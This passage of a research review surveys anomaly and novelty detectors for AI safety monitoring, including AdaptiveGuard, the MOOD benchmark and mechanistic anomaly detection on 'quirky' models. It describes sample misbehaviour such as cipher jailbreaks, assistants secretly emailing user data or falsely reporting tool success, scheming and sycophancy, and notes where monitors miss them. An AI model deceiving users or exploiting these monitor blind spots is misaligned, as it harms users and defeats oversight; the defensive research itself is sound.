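Ganguly and colleagues describe T3 as producing 37 times fewer false alarms on OffensEval than the best baseline, but that baseline had a false alarm rate of 75.2%. Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, had a rate of 51.7%, about 26 times T3's. On Civil Comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3.

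The larger problem is that in each test the safe examples were instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones came from another dataset, often of social media posts. A detector could score well by distinguishing posts from instructions, and it would then presumably flag a friendly post too. Image tests had the same weakness before ImageNet-OOD.

Two further experiments show how much the results depend on the choice of safe text. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate preferred from rejected replies in an Anthropic dataset where even the preferred replies contain a lot of profanity, and no method did much better than chance. On a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as innocent study questions, T3 reached an AUROC of 98%, but the safe examples may again have differed from the attacks in style as well as intent.

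Ganguly and colleagues also report that older OOD scores fail badly on text. Some of these failures seem to come from how they adapted the scores. One method had an AUROC of 10.6% on the Davidson data, which means it ranked the texts mostly in reverse. In a separate demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, a plain Mahalanobis distance reached 94.4%, so it is hard to say how much T3's more elaborate measures add.

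### AdaptiveGuard: flag the new attack, then learn it

For *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that had built a customer assistant on a language model. The company's older assistant was safe because customers could only choose from fixed menus, but the new one accepts any text. In a preliminary test, the guard model LlamaGuard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the prompts were disguised in three different ways.

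AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier, based on GPT-2, that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. It also uses the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues to flag any prompt that is far from both classes. A plainly worded harmful prompt is close to the unsafe class, so it counts as in-distribution.

Yang and colleagues also train on 17,176 jailbreak prompts as outliers, so their method is not purely one-class. An extra loss term, like the one in the 2020 energy paper, separates the energy scores of these prompts from those of ordinary prompts.

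The test set had 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe. Mahalanobis distance caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. Mahalanobis distance balanced recall and precision better than three other methods from earlier OOD research: the energy score, a likelihood ratio and an ensemble.

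After detecting a new attack, AdaptiveGuard trains on it by adjusting a small set of added parameters. It typically needed two such updates to reach its best detection rate on a new type of attack, while LlamaGuard needed four. AdaptiveGuard's performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed after the updates.

The experiment leaves out unusual but harmless prompts. Some of the attacks encode a request or translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, and an innocent question in the same language would probably look just as strange. The updates also used only prompts that the researchers already knew to be jailbreaks. In deployment, some flagged prompts would be innocent, and somebody would have to check for these before each update, or the system would learn to block the people who wrote them.

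### When harmless inputs are unusual too

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) studies this problem directly in models that accept pictures as well as text. Its first experiment uses the same test as JailDAM, an existing one-class detector. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to the internal activations of the model LLaVA on only 414 harmless examples detected three collections of jailbreaks with an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 95.5% for JailDAM. It also outperformed several more elaborate methods.

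The researchers took this near-perfect score as a sign that the test was too easy. All the harmless test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, so anything that looked different was an attack. When they added new kinds of harmless inputs, including questions about medical images and plain text instructions, the AUROC of their own reproduction of JailDAM fell from 91.3% to 70.6%. They did not run the Mahalanobis detector on this harder test, but it also learns only from harmless examples and would probably have the same weakness.

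JailDAM compresses and reconstructs each input's features, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. The average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, which therefore looked slightly more suspicious than the attacks. The share of alarms that were correct also fell from 95% to 57%, partly because the second test contained more harmless inputs.

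Their remedy, Representational Contrastive Scoring, compares each input with known attacks as well as with harmless examples. A small network first compresses the activations in a way that separates the two groups. One version of the score is then

s(x) = min over harmless sets of D(x) − min over malicious sets of D(x)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of a training dataset. A high score means a likely attack. Suppose a medical question and a jailbreak both lie at a distance of 9 from the nearest harmless set. A one-class detector can't tell them apart. If the medical question is 14 from the nearest malicious set and the jailbreak is 4 from it, their scores are −5 and 5.

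The subtraction serves the same purpose as in the relative Mahalanobis distance. The researchers justify it as an approximation to a likelihood ratio and name Outlier Exposure as an inspiration. On a harder test with new sources of harmless inputs and some new types of attack, this version had an AUROC of 98.6% with LLaVA, compared with 78.9% for JailDAM. Adding malicious examples to JailDAM raised its AUROC to 91.5%, so the contrast alone accounts for much of the gain.

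Even so, the Mahalanobis version wrongly flagged 15% of harmless inputs with LLaVA and 24% with another model, Qwen. A version based on nearest neighbours wrongly flagged 10% with LLaVA. The researchers had set the thresholds using data similar to the training data, and those thresholds apparently did not work well on new kinds of harmless input.

The contrast also removes part of the appeal of novelty detection, because someone has to find some new attacks before the method can detect them. Both versions failed on conversations that become harmful gradually over several turns until they were given examples of such attacks. Five to ten examples greatly improved detection, which is useful to a developer who has found a new attack and wants to stop it from spreading.

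### What developers say they use

The probe and the classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe both learn from exchanges labelled as harmful or harmless, and neither measures distance from normal data. Cunningham and colleagues also quote OpenAI's account of a similar two-stage system, whose first stage is a fast classifier that decides whether the content is about biology. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for jailbreak attempts.

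Developers also study usage in bulk. Anthropic described one system for doing so, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarizes each conversation, software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model gives each group a title and description. This can reveal, for example, a network of accounts that send nearly the same prompts to produce spam, even if each conversation looks harmless on its own.

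Clio comes closest to the older methods because it uses distances between embeddings, but it uses them to group conversations, not to score how far each one lies from normal use. To protect privacy, it also leaves out groups with too few conversations or accounts. Its results can therefore omit a single strange conversation that an anomaly detector would pick out.

A language model can monitor an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, by reading the record of what the agent wrote and did. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that one model could often catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. They studied this during training, so the result is not evidence about monitoring in a finished product. This kind of monitor is given a description of misbehaviour to look for, though it might also notice something odd that the description doesn't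 mention.

None of these accounts includes a component that scores how far an input is from normal data, but developers may still have one. Sharma and colleagues say they leave out some details to keep their system secure. A developer would have good reason to keep a novelty detector secret, because an attacker who knew what counted as normal input could imitate it. Anthropic's researchers had at least experimented with a novelty detector in 2022.

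AdaptiveGuard's false alarm rate of about 3.5% is 70 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refuses, so blocking every flagged prompt would be unacceptable. A novelty detector with a similar rate could instead send flagged prompts to a second check, as Anthropic's probe already does with 5.5% of traffic. The second check would have to decide whether an unfamiliar prompt is dangerous, which a classifier trained on named harms may be unable to do. People could not review the prompts instead, because 3.5% of millions of exchanges a day is far too many to read.

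## The MOOD benchmark: detecting kinds of misbehaviour absent from training

In May 2026 Feng, Srivastava and colleagues released MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for testing whether novelty detectors can catch what guard models miss. They tested their narrowly trained monitors on seven kinds of failure absent from the training data. The detectors included the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, so MOOD is the most direct test of these older scores on this newer problem.

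### Seven kinds of failure

The training data consist of safe and unsafe conversations built from prompts in a public Anthropic dataset. In a typical unsafe conversation, a user asks which countries have less intelligent people, and the assistant answers with a list. The seven test sets contain other kinds of misbehaviour. Two involve tool calls, which are a language model's requests to run software.

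| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A user asks a harmful question in a simple letter-substitution cipher. |
| Tool-call deception, missing tools | A request to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready. |
| Tool-call deception, hidden calls | A user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone. |
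| Insecure code | The assistant completes a database program in a way that lets outsiders insert their own commands. |
| Scheming | The assistant writes out a plan to harm the user, then advises an angry driver to take a walk on the hard shoulder. |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant showers a user with praise for asking whether spark plugs need checking. |
| Controlling | The assistant answers ordinary questions with advice that is subtly bad for the user. |

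To check that the training data lacked these failures, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each kind and had it look for matching conversations. It found matches in 93% to 100% of the conversations in each test set, but in the guard's training data the figure was at most 1.4% for each of five kinds, 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute the training-data matches mostly to the judging model's mistakes. If some of the matches for controlling behaviour were real, they would help explain why the plain guard already did well on that test. The test conversations also overlap with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging long or complicated text.

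### Adding the scores

The guard is a pretrained language model with a classification layer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it to label whole conversations as safe or unsafe. For the Mahalanobis detector, they fitted one Gaussian to the guard's last-layer activations at the last token of each safe training conversation. This is the 2018 formula with a single class. The perplexity detector is a second language model, fine-tuned to predict safe conversations, and its score is the average perplexity per token.

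The combined monitor adds the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances typically lie between 50 and 100 here, while the guard's logits are much smaller. When Feng and colleagues used both detectors, they normalized the two scores and averaged them to get S_OOD.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and an ordinary safe conversation has a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60. Its total is −4 + 0.1 × 60 = 2. A familiar kind of harmful conversation with a guard score of 3 and the same distance gets 9. The guard might miss a new kind of failure and score it −2, but a distance of 95 would bring its total to 7.5. With a threshold of 5, the monitor flags both harmful conversations and not the safe one.

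If λ were 1, the distances would outweigh the guard scores. A safe but slightly odd conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 70 would get 66, higher than the familiar harmful conversation's 63. Feng and colleagues therefore chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar harmful conversations the monitor caught. Choosing λ this way requires no examples of the new failures, unlike the tuning in the original ODIN and Mahalanobis papers.

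They set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of safe conversations like those in training, and they report recall at that threshold.

### What the detectors added

The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
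| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

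The average includes the familiar harms, so it overstates how well every monitor generalizes. Over the seven new kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% for the guard to 39.2% with both detectors. That is a gain of 7.9 points, compared with 6.9 in the average, but the monitor still misses about six in ten of the failures it was built to find.

The ensemble of five guards, which uses the highest of their scores, did slightly worse than a single guard. Feng and colleagues found that the five guards' scores were highly correlated. This is unsurprising because all five started from the same pretrained network, whereas the networks in the deep ensembles of 2017 each started from different random weights.

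Prompting a model to rate conversations also worked badly. Feng and colleagues had an instruction-tuned version of Gemma score each one from 0 to 100 against written principles. Its average recall was 18.2%, and the other five models they tried averaged zero. The models occasionally gave safe conversations very bad scores, and if more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible score, no threshold can keep false alarms at 1% and still catch anything.

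The gain from the detectors depends heavily on how many false alarms a developer will accept. At a false alarm rate of 2%, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%, but at 0.5% it raised recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%. These figures come from an appendix whose values at 1% are slightly lower than those in the main results, so the comparison is rough. Even the strictest setting here, 0.5%, is ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refuse, so this monitor, like AdaptiveGuard, would be better suited to a first screening than to blocking.

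### Why jailbreaks were easier than insecure code

Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens to see why that detector helped in some cases and not others. In a sycophantic answer, the flattery runs through the whole text, and many tokens are unexpected. But almost every token is ordinary in one example of tool-call deception, where a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls its only tool, a mortgage calculator.

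Averaging hides such a small anomaly. If a conversation has 200 tokens with a perplexity of 5 and five of them rise to 100, the average rises only to about 7.4. If half of the tokens rise to just 20, the average reaches 12.5. Giving most of the weight to the most suspicious stretch of text, as the Anthropic probe described earlier does, might help, but it would also make the score more sensitive to a rare name or a typo in a harmless conversation.

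The researchers studied the Mahalanobis distance using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. In the guard built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also fell along this line, so the guard could already judge many of them and the distance added little. Tool-call deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and the distance produced the largest relative gains on them.

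Relative gains, however, make the detector look more effective than it is. For insecure code, this guard's recall rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain that still leaves nearly all the bad code undetected. For jailbreaks, it rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. To be detected, a conversation evidently has to be more unusual than almost all safe ones, and by enough to outweigh a confident "safe" rating from the guard.

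Insecure code poses a more basic difficulty because it can be harmful without being unusual. The database program is dangerous because of one line that pastes a user's text into a command, and programmers write such lines all the time. A detector of unusual text therefore has little to detect. No method in the main comparison reached 2% on insecure code. The best result on either kind of tool-call deception was 14.7%, from the rating method that did so badly elsewhere.

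The guard's own activations gave better distances than those of the original pretrained model. With the pretrained model's last-token activations, average recall was 39.4%, hardly above the guard alone, compared with 44.8% for the guard's own. One might have predicted the opposite, because Li and colleagues argued in *Position* that a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to identify OOD inputs, and Feng and colleagues agree that a model's activations can lose distinctions its training didn't require. Training on safety seems to bring out features that matter for new safety failures too, even if it discards others.

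### Disguise or harm?

Monitors may catch some jailbreaks by detecting their form. A conversation fits MOOD's description of a jailbreak if the user encodes a message, surrounds a harmful question with irrelevant material or sets up a make-believe scene. The assistant's answer doesn't have to be harmful. In the published cipher example, the user asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant replies with a general account of how such systems work. Flagging that exchange is reasonable, but a monitor could do it just by detecting the cipher.

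The scheming test has a similar weakness. The assistant must reveal its hidden goal in writing before it answers, and presumably few of the familiar conversations contain any visible reasoning, so a detector may be responding to the layout rather than to the scheming. The test doesn't cover models that scheme without writing down their plans, which would probably be harder to detect.

To find out, one would have to test harmless conversations of the same form, such as a cake recipe in the same cipher or visible reasoning about a holiday. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of design for language models that act as monitors. Its 3,010 test cases pair misbehaviour with benign counterparts in question answering, programming and reasoning, and it reports missed cases and false alarms separately. MOOD has one set of harmless but unfamiliar conversations, which shows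 how much the lack of matched harmless cases could matter.

### The Swahili test

Feng and colleagues kept the same thresholds and ran the Gemma monitors on safe conversations in Swahili, including a knock-knock joke about bananas.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + a model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
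| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis monitor flagged nearly everything in Swahili, as expected, because it measures distance from mostly English text. The guard scored perfectly by never flagging Swahili, but a guard that couldn't understand the language at all might do the same. In the second row, an instruction-following model that rates its uncertainty about a conversation adds only a third as much recall as both detectors together, but it adds almost no flags in Swahili.

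Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6%. The Mahalanobis formula makes it likely that so few examples can have this effect, because they stretch the Gaussian towards Swahili. Suppose 10,000 familiar conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili ones lie 100 units away in that direction. Their squared Mahalanobis distance is 10,000. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance by about (20/10,000) × 100² = 20, to 21, which reduces the squared distance to about 476.

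It has also stretched towards anything else in that direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. Recall stayed at 44.8%, but none of the seven kinds of failure is specific to Swahili, so recall couldn't reflect a drop in detecting those conversations. Attackers who translate their requests, as in the AdaptiveGuard tests, could exploit such a drop. After the correction, the monitor relies more on the guard for Swahili, and the guard was trained on the same restricted dataset.

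Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have verified that the flagged conversations are harmless. This is plausible when many harmless conversations of a new kind arrive at once. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 1% of them suddenly come in a new language. The monitor flags about 9,800 of these 10,000 conversations and 9,900 of the other 990,000, so the number of alarms roughly doubles. The staff would probably notice thousands of similar alarms, read a few and add 20 examples.

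The correction works less well for rare inputs, such as someone's private shorthand or a file format that three customers use, because there are so many kinds that nobody would collect 20 examples of each. The first users to do something new would also be flagged before any correction, and if a flag means a refusal, these would often be people who write in less common languages. Even the corrected rate of 7.6% is more than seven times the rate for familiar conversations.

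### Bigger models and more varied training data

A developer could instead use a bigger guard. With Qwen2.5 models, the guard's average recall was 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% at 7 billion and 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest guard raised its recall to 36.7%, slightly above that of the largest guard, which is about 20 times its size. The Mahalanobis distance adds almost no computation because the guard already computes the activations, while perplexity needs a second model.

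Feng and colleagues expect the trend to continue in larger models, but in the Gemma family, recall with both detectors rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion. At that largest size, the detectors added only 0.4 points to the guard's recall. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which were the same for all sizes, didn't suit the largest model. The smallest Gemma monitor with both detectors also did worse than the plain 9-billion-parameter guard, so the comparison with a much bigger guard holds for only one of the two model families.

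The other obvious remedy is more varied training data, which commercial developers already use. To test it, Feng and colleagues trained six Gemma guards for each kind of failure. They trained each guard on the original data plus one of the other six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six guards flagged it. They then trained a single guard on all six other kinds. If the single guard does better, the variety itself must be helping, beyond any resemblance between the tested kind and one of the training kinds.

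| Test set | Original guard | With both detectors | Six guards, one extra kind each | One guard, six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
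| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The single guard clearly outperformed the six on scheming and hidden tool calls but did about the same or worse on most other kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone. They also point to failures in deployed systems, including the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI described in April 2025.

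The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six guards is allowed a 1% false alarm rate, so together they may flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single guard may flag only 1%. Variety probably helps more than these results suggest.

Averaged over the seven kinds of misbehaviour in the table, the guard with varied training data caught 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Much of the difference comes from the two kinds of tool-call deception, where the guard with varied data could learn to catch one from examples of the other. Without those two, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and the original guard with detectors caught more jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling behaviour. A developer can use both approaches, since the Mahalanobis distance can be computed from any guard's activations. But if labelled examples of related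 failures exist, collecting them looks like the better first step.

### Were these failures really out of distribution?

MOOD controls the data used to fine-tune the guards for safety, but not the pretraining data of the underlying models. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 were pretrained on huge text collections, which must contain plenty of flattery and insecure code. Some of the jailbreaks come from a paper published in 2023, before either model was released. The failures are OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, just as CIFAR-10's trucks were for a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

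This hardly matters to someone building a monitor today. Any monitor they build will start from a pretrained model, and MOOD measures what they want to know, which is whether it catches a failure that nobody has labelled. The results are much weaker evidence about failures that no existing text describes, which are the ones that worry people most about future systems. It is also unclear whether pretraining raises or lowers the scores. It may help a guard recognize malice in a new setting, but it may also make bad code more predictable and so harder for the perplexity detector to flag.

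### An earlier version and two other approaches

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, describe a benchmark called MAAD, on which the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline across seven kinds of failure. For MAAD they cite "Benchmarking Anomaly Detection for Large Language Model Alignment", by the same four researchers who made MOOD. MAAD is almost certainly an earlier version of MOOD, so the two results shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Feng and colleagues have released their code and data, so others can replicate the work fairly easily.

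Other researchers look for signs that many kinds of misbehaviour have in common. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* divides misalignment into 18 indicators and trains linear probes to detect them in a model's activations. On benchmarks outside the training distribution, the probes reached an AUROC of 93.5%, about as good as a strong language model acting as judge, with few false alarms on benign traffic. This doesn't show that the probes would beat MOOD's monitors, because AUROC and recall at a 1% false alarm rate measure different things. The approach assumes that new failures will share some of the 18 indicators, but harmless input that is merely unusual, such as a conversation in Swahili, has no obvious reason to set off the probes.

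*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, uses a reasoning model to examine how people respond to an assistant and infer whether it did something wrong, and what. The method doesn't need a definition of normal text, and a user's complaint about a playlist that doesn't exist would be a strong clue. But it finds failures only after they have happened, and only if the user notices them. For example, someone who asks whether 17 is prime and gets the right answer has no reason to complain about an email they never saw.

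## Mechanistic anomaly detection: looking for unusual reasons behind normal-looking answers

MOOD's monitors flag conversations that seem harmful or unusual. A model could also give an ordinary-looking answer for a bad reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch this by examining what happens inside the model. Paul Christiano proposed it in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

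### A diamond that only appears safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the underlying problem. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program looks for actions that make the predicted footage look good. Some of those actions might only tamper with the cameras.

In Christiano's main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. If a robber steals the diamond and feeds the cameras a false image, a good model predicts the same picture as when the diamond is safe, but presumably reaches that prediction differently.

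Christiano would start with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. He would then look for an explanation of how the model's computation produces the prediction in those cases, for example that light keeps reflecting off an object that stays put. When the model predicts a safe diamond for a new input, the monitor checks whether the explanation still accounts for the prediction. If the cameras no longer record light from the vault, the explanation fails and the monitor flags the case.

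Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from checking whether the input is unusual. Repainting the vault would make the input unusual, but the diamond would still appear on camera for the normal reason. Conversely, a familiar-looking input could trigger an abnormal computation.

Nobody has an adequate definition of "explanation" for a large network. Christiano's center was trying to develop one, though he thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would prove impossible. He still described how a monitor could use them.

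Suppose an explanation attributes the safe-looking diamond to three causes in the trusted data. Nobody tried to steal it in 95% of cases, a guard stopped a thief in 4.9%, and tampering went unnoticed in 0.1%. The developer doesn't know which causes are bad, but is confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of cases. Any set of causes that covers at least 99% could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The monitor flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. The set without tampering covers 99.9%, so the monitor flags tampering. The set without the guard covers only 95.1%, which is below the threshold, so the monitor doesn't flag cases in which a guard stops a thief. If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.5% of the trusted cases, the monitor would flag those cases too.

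Like one-class detection, the proposal needs no examples of the failure. Experiments so far have mostly used older distance measures in place of the missing explanations, such as the Mahalanobis distance between activations, which MOOD also uses. But activations reflect the topic, language and names in a prompt as well as how the model reaches its answer, so a large distance may just mean that the input is unusual.

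### Alice and Bob

To test such a detector, researchers need a model that produces answers in two known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 of them by fine-tuning eight pretrained models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, such as 69 for 34 + 25, and says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

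To build their detector, Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the right answer from the model's activations on Alice's easy questions. They combined the probes' outputs into a short vector for each question, fitted a Gaussian to these vectors, and used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

AUROC averaged 95% with the best probes. It was close to 100% on most tasks, but on the three tasks where the models behaved much the same for both characters, it was between 69% and 90%, depending on the probe.

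AUROC doesn't account for the difficulty of choosing a threshold, which Mallen and colleagues mention. Suppose Alice's easy questions have distances around 5, her hard ones around 20 and Bob's hard ones around 30. AUROC on the hard questions would be 100%, but a threshold chosen from the easy questions would flag all of Alice's hard ones along with Bob's.

The names also made the test too easy. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score by checking which name appeared in the prompt. The group therefore created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and test prompts used twelve other names of each kind. The original detector did significantly worse on this version.

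### Looking for the mechanism

EleutherAI then tried many other detectors and published the results as Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the new version of the tasks. Some detectors used the activations directly, and others used estimates of which parts of the network had influenced the answer. They made these estimates with attribution patching, which approximates what would happen if one part's output were replaced by its average:

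effect ≈ (ā − a) · ∇_a (z_yes − z_no)

Here a is the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and ā is that head's average output. The gradient measures how strongly the output affects the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". If the output is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, replacing the output with its average would lower the gap by about 1. The effects for all heads describe what the answer depended on, which is closer to Christiano's idea of a reason than the raw activations are. A variant called probe shift estimates how much these replacements would harm a probe that predicts the model's answer.

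Johnston and colleagues scored these features with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which is high when an input has fewer trusted examples nearby than its nearest neighbours do. The table shows average AUROC. The last row is for a detector that sees the whole test set at once, without labels for Alice and Bob.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 81.6% | 74.1% |
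| Activations, local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 84.6% | 65.2% |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Activations, whole batch | 93.6% | 79.1% |

On Mistral, activations with the local outlier factor average 84.6% on the nine tasks they share with attribution and probe shift, which average about 83.7% and 83.8%. The full averages put attribution and probe shift slightly ahead because they include squaring, an easy task that is missing from the activation results. Differences of a point or two mean little, though, since EleutherAI's earlier progress report gave 87.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations and the paper gives 81.6%.

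More elaborate ways of describing the activations didn't help either. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are mostly inactive, scored about 73% to 74% on Llama. Across tasks and layers, their results closely tracked those of the plain Mahalanobis distance (r = 0.99). Johnston and colleagues also briefly tried a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, which Anthropic had used in 2022, and found it worse than the ordinary one.

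Features based on the mechanism sometimes worked where activations failed. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the local outlier factor scored 95.7% on attribution features and only 51.3% on activations. The two kinds of feature therefore contain partly different information, but simply joining them didn't improve average detection.

### Why whole batches helped

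The batch detector adapts SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues' 2021 defence against poisoned training data. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data have the same variance in every direction, then looks for directions in which the new batch varies much more. Its score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the most variable direction.

To see why this can help so much, suppose that normal activations have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 independent directions, and that Bob's activations are shifted by 4 in one of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a sum of 4,096 squares, which for Alice's questions averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. Bob's shift adds only 16 on average, so the AUROC is about 55%. But in a batch with equal numbers of Alice's and Bob's questions, the variance in the shifted direction is 5 instead of 1. A detector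 that finds this direction and measures distance only along it would have an AUROC above 99%.

The advantage depends on having many similar anomalies. If only 1% of the batch came from Bob, the variance in that direction would be about 1.16, which is much harder to notice among thousands of directions. In EleutherAI's tests, anomalies were not rare, and all the anomalies in a given task followed the same flawed rule. The group acknowledges that batches might not help if every anomaly were a new kind. A batch also can't be judged until it is complete, which may be too late if a single bad action could do serious harm.

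### Good on arithmetic, unreliable elsewhere

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the next table, "single" means the local outlier factor applied to activations, and "batch" means the detector for whole batches.

| Task | Mistral, single | Mistral, batch | Llama, single | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic tasks, average | 99.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
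| City populations | 98.7% | 100% | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Hemispheres | 84.6% | 100% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| Implication or contradiction | 51.3% | 81.4% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Science questions | 61.9% | 63.7% | 57.2% | 38.6% |
| Positive or negative reviews | 65.8% | 97.5% | 48.8% | 78.9% |

Llama's averages in the earlier table make its results look a little worse than they are, because they include three tasks where there was little for a detector to find. Llama did not properly learn to behave differently for Bob on hemispheres, implication or science questions. Without these tasks, the average for activations with the local outlier factor rises from 76.2% to 84.3%, though five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.

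The science questions also had a flaw. The right answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the test examples, so even Alice's test questions were very unlike the trusted data. The city population questions had a similar imbalance, but detectors still did very well on them with Mistral.

The results on populations and reviews are more worrying, because Llama did learn Bob's rule on both. In its second progress report, EleutherAI called the results discouraging because a model could apparently develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

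They also say detection may get harder as models are trained on more data. Llama 3.1 8B is the more capable of the two models. Anthropic found the opposite trend in 2022, with larger models making unusual requests easier to detect. Two models are too few to establish either trend.

### Why separation predicts success

EleutherAI found that success depended largely on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were:

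S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

The numerator is the squared distance between the two average activations, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations together. No detector using the Mahalanobis distance did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the example with 4,096 directions, S is about 16/4,100, or 0.004, which is too low for the ordinary distance to work well, even though the two groups hardly overlap in the one direction where they differ.

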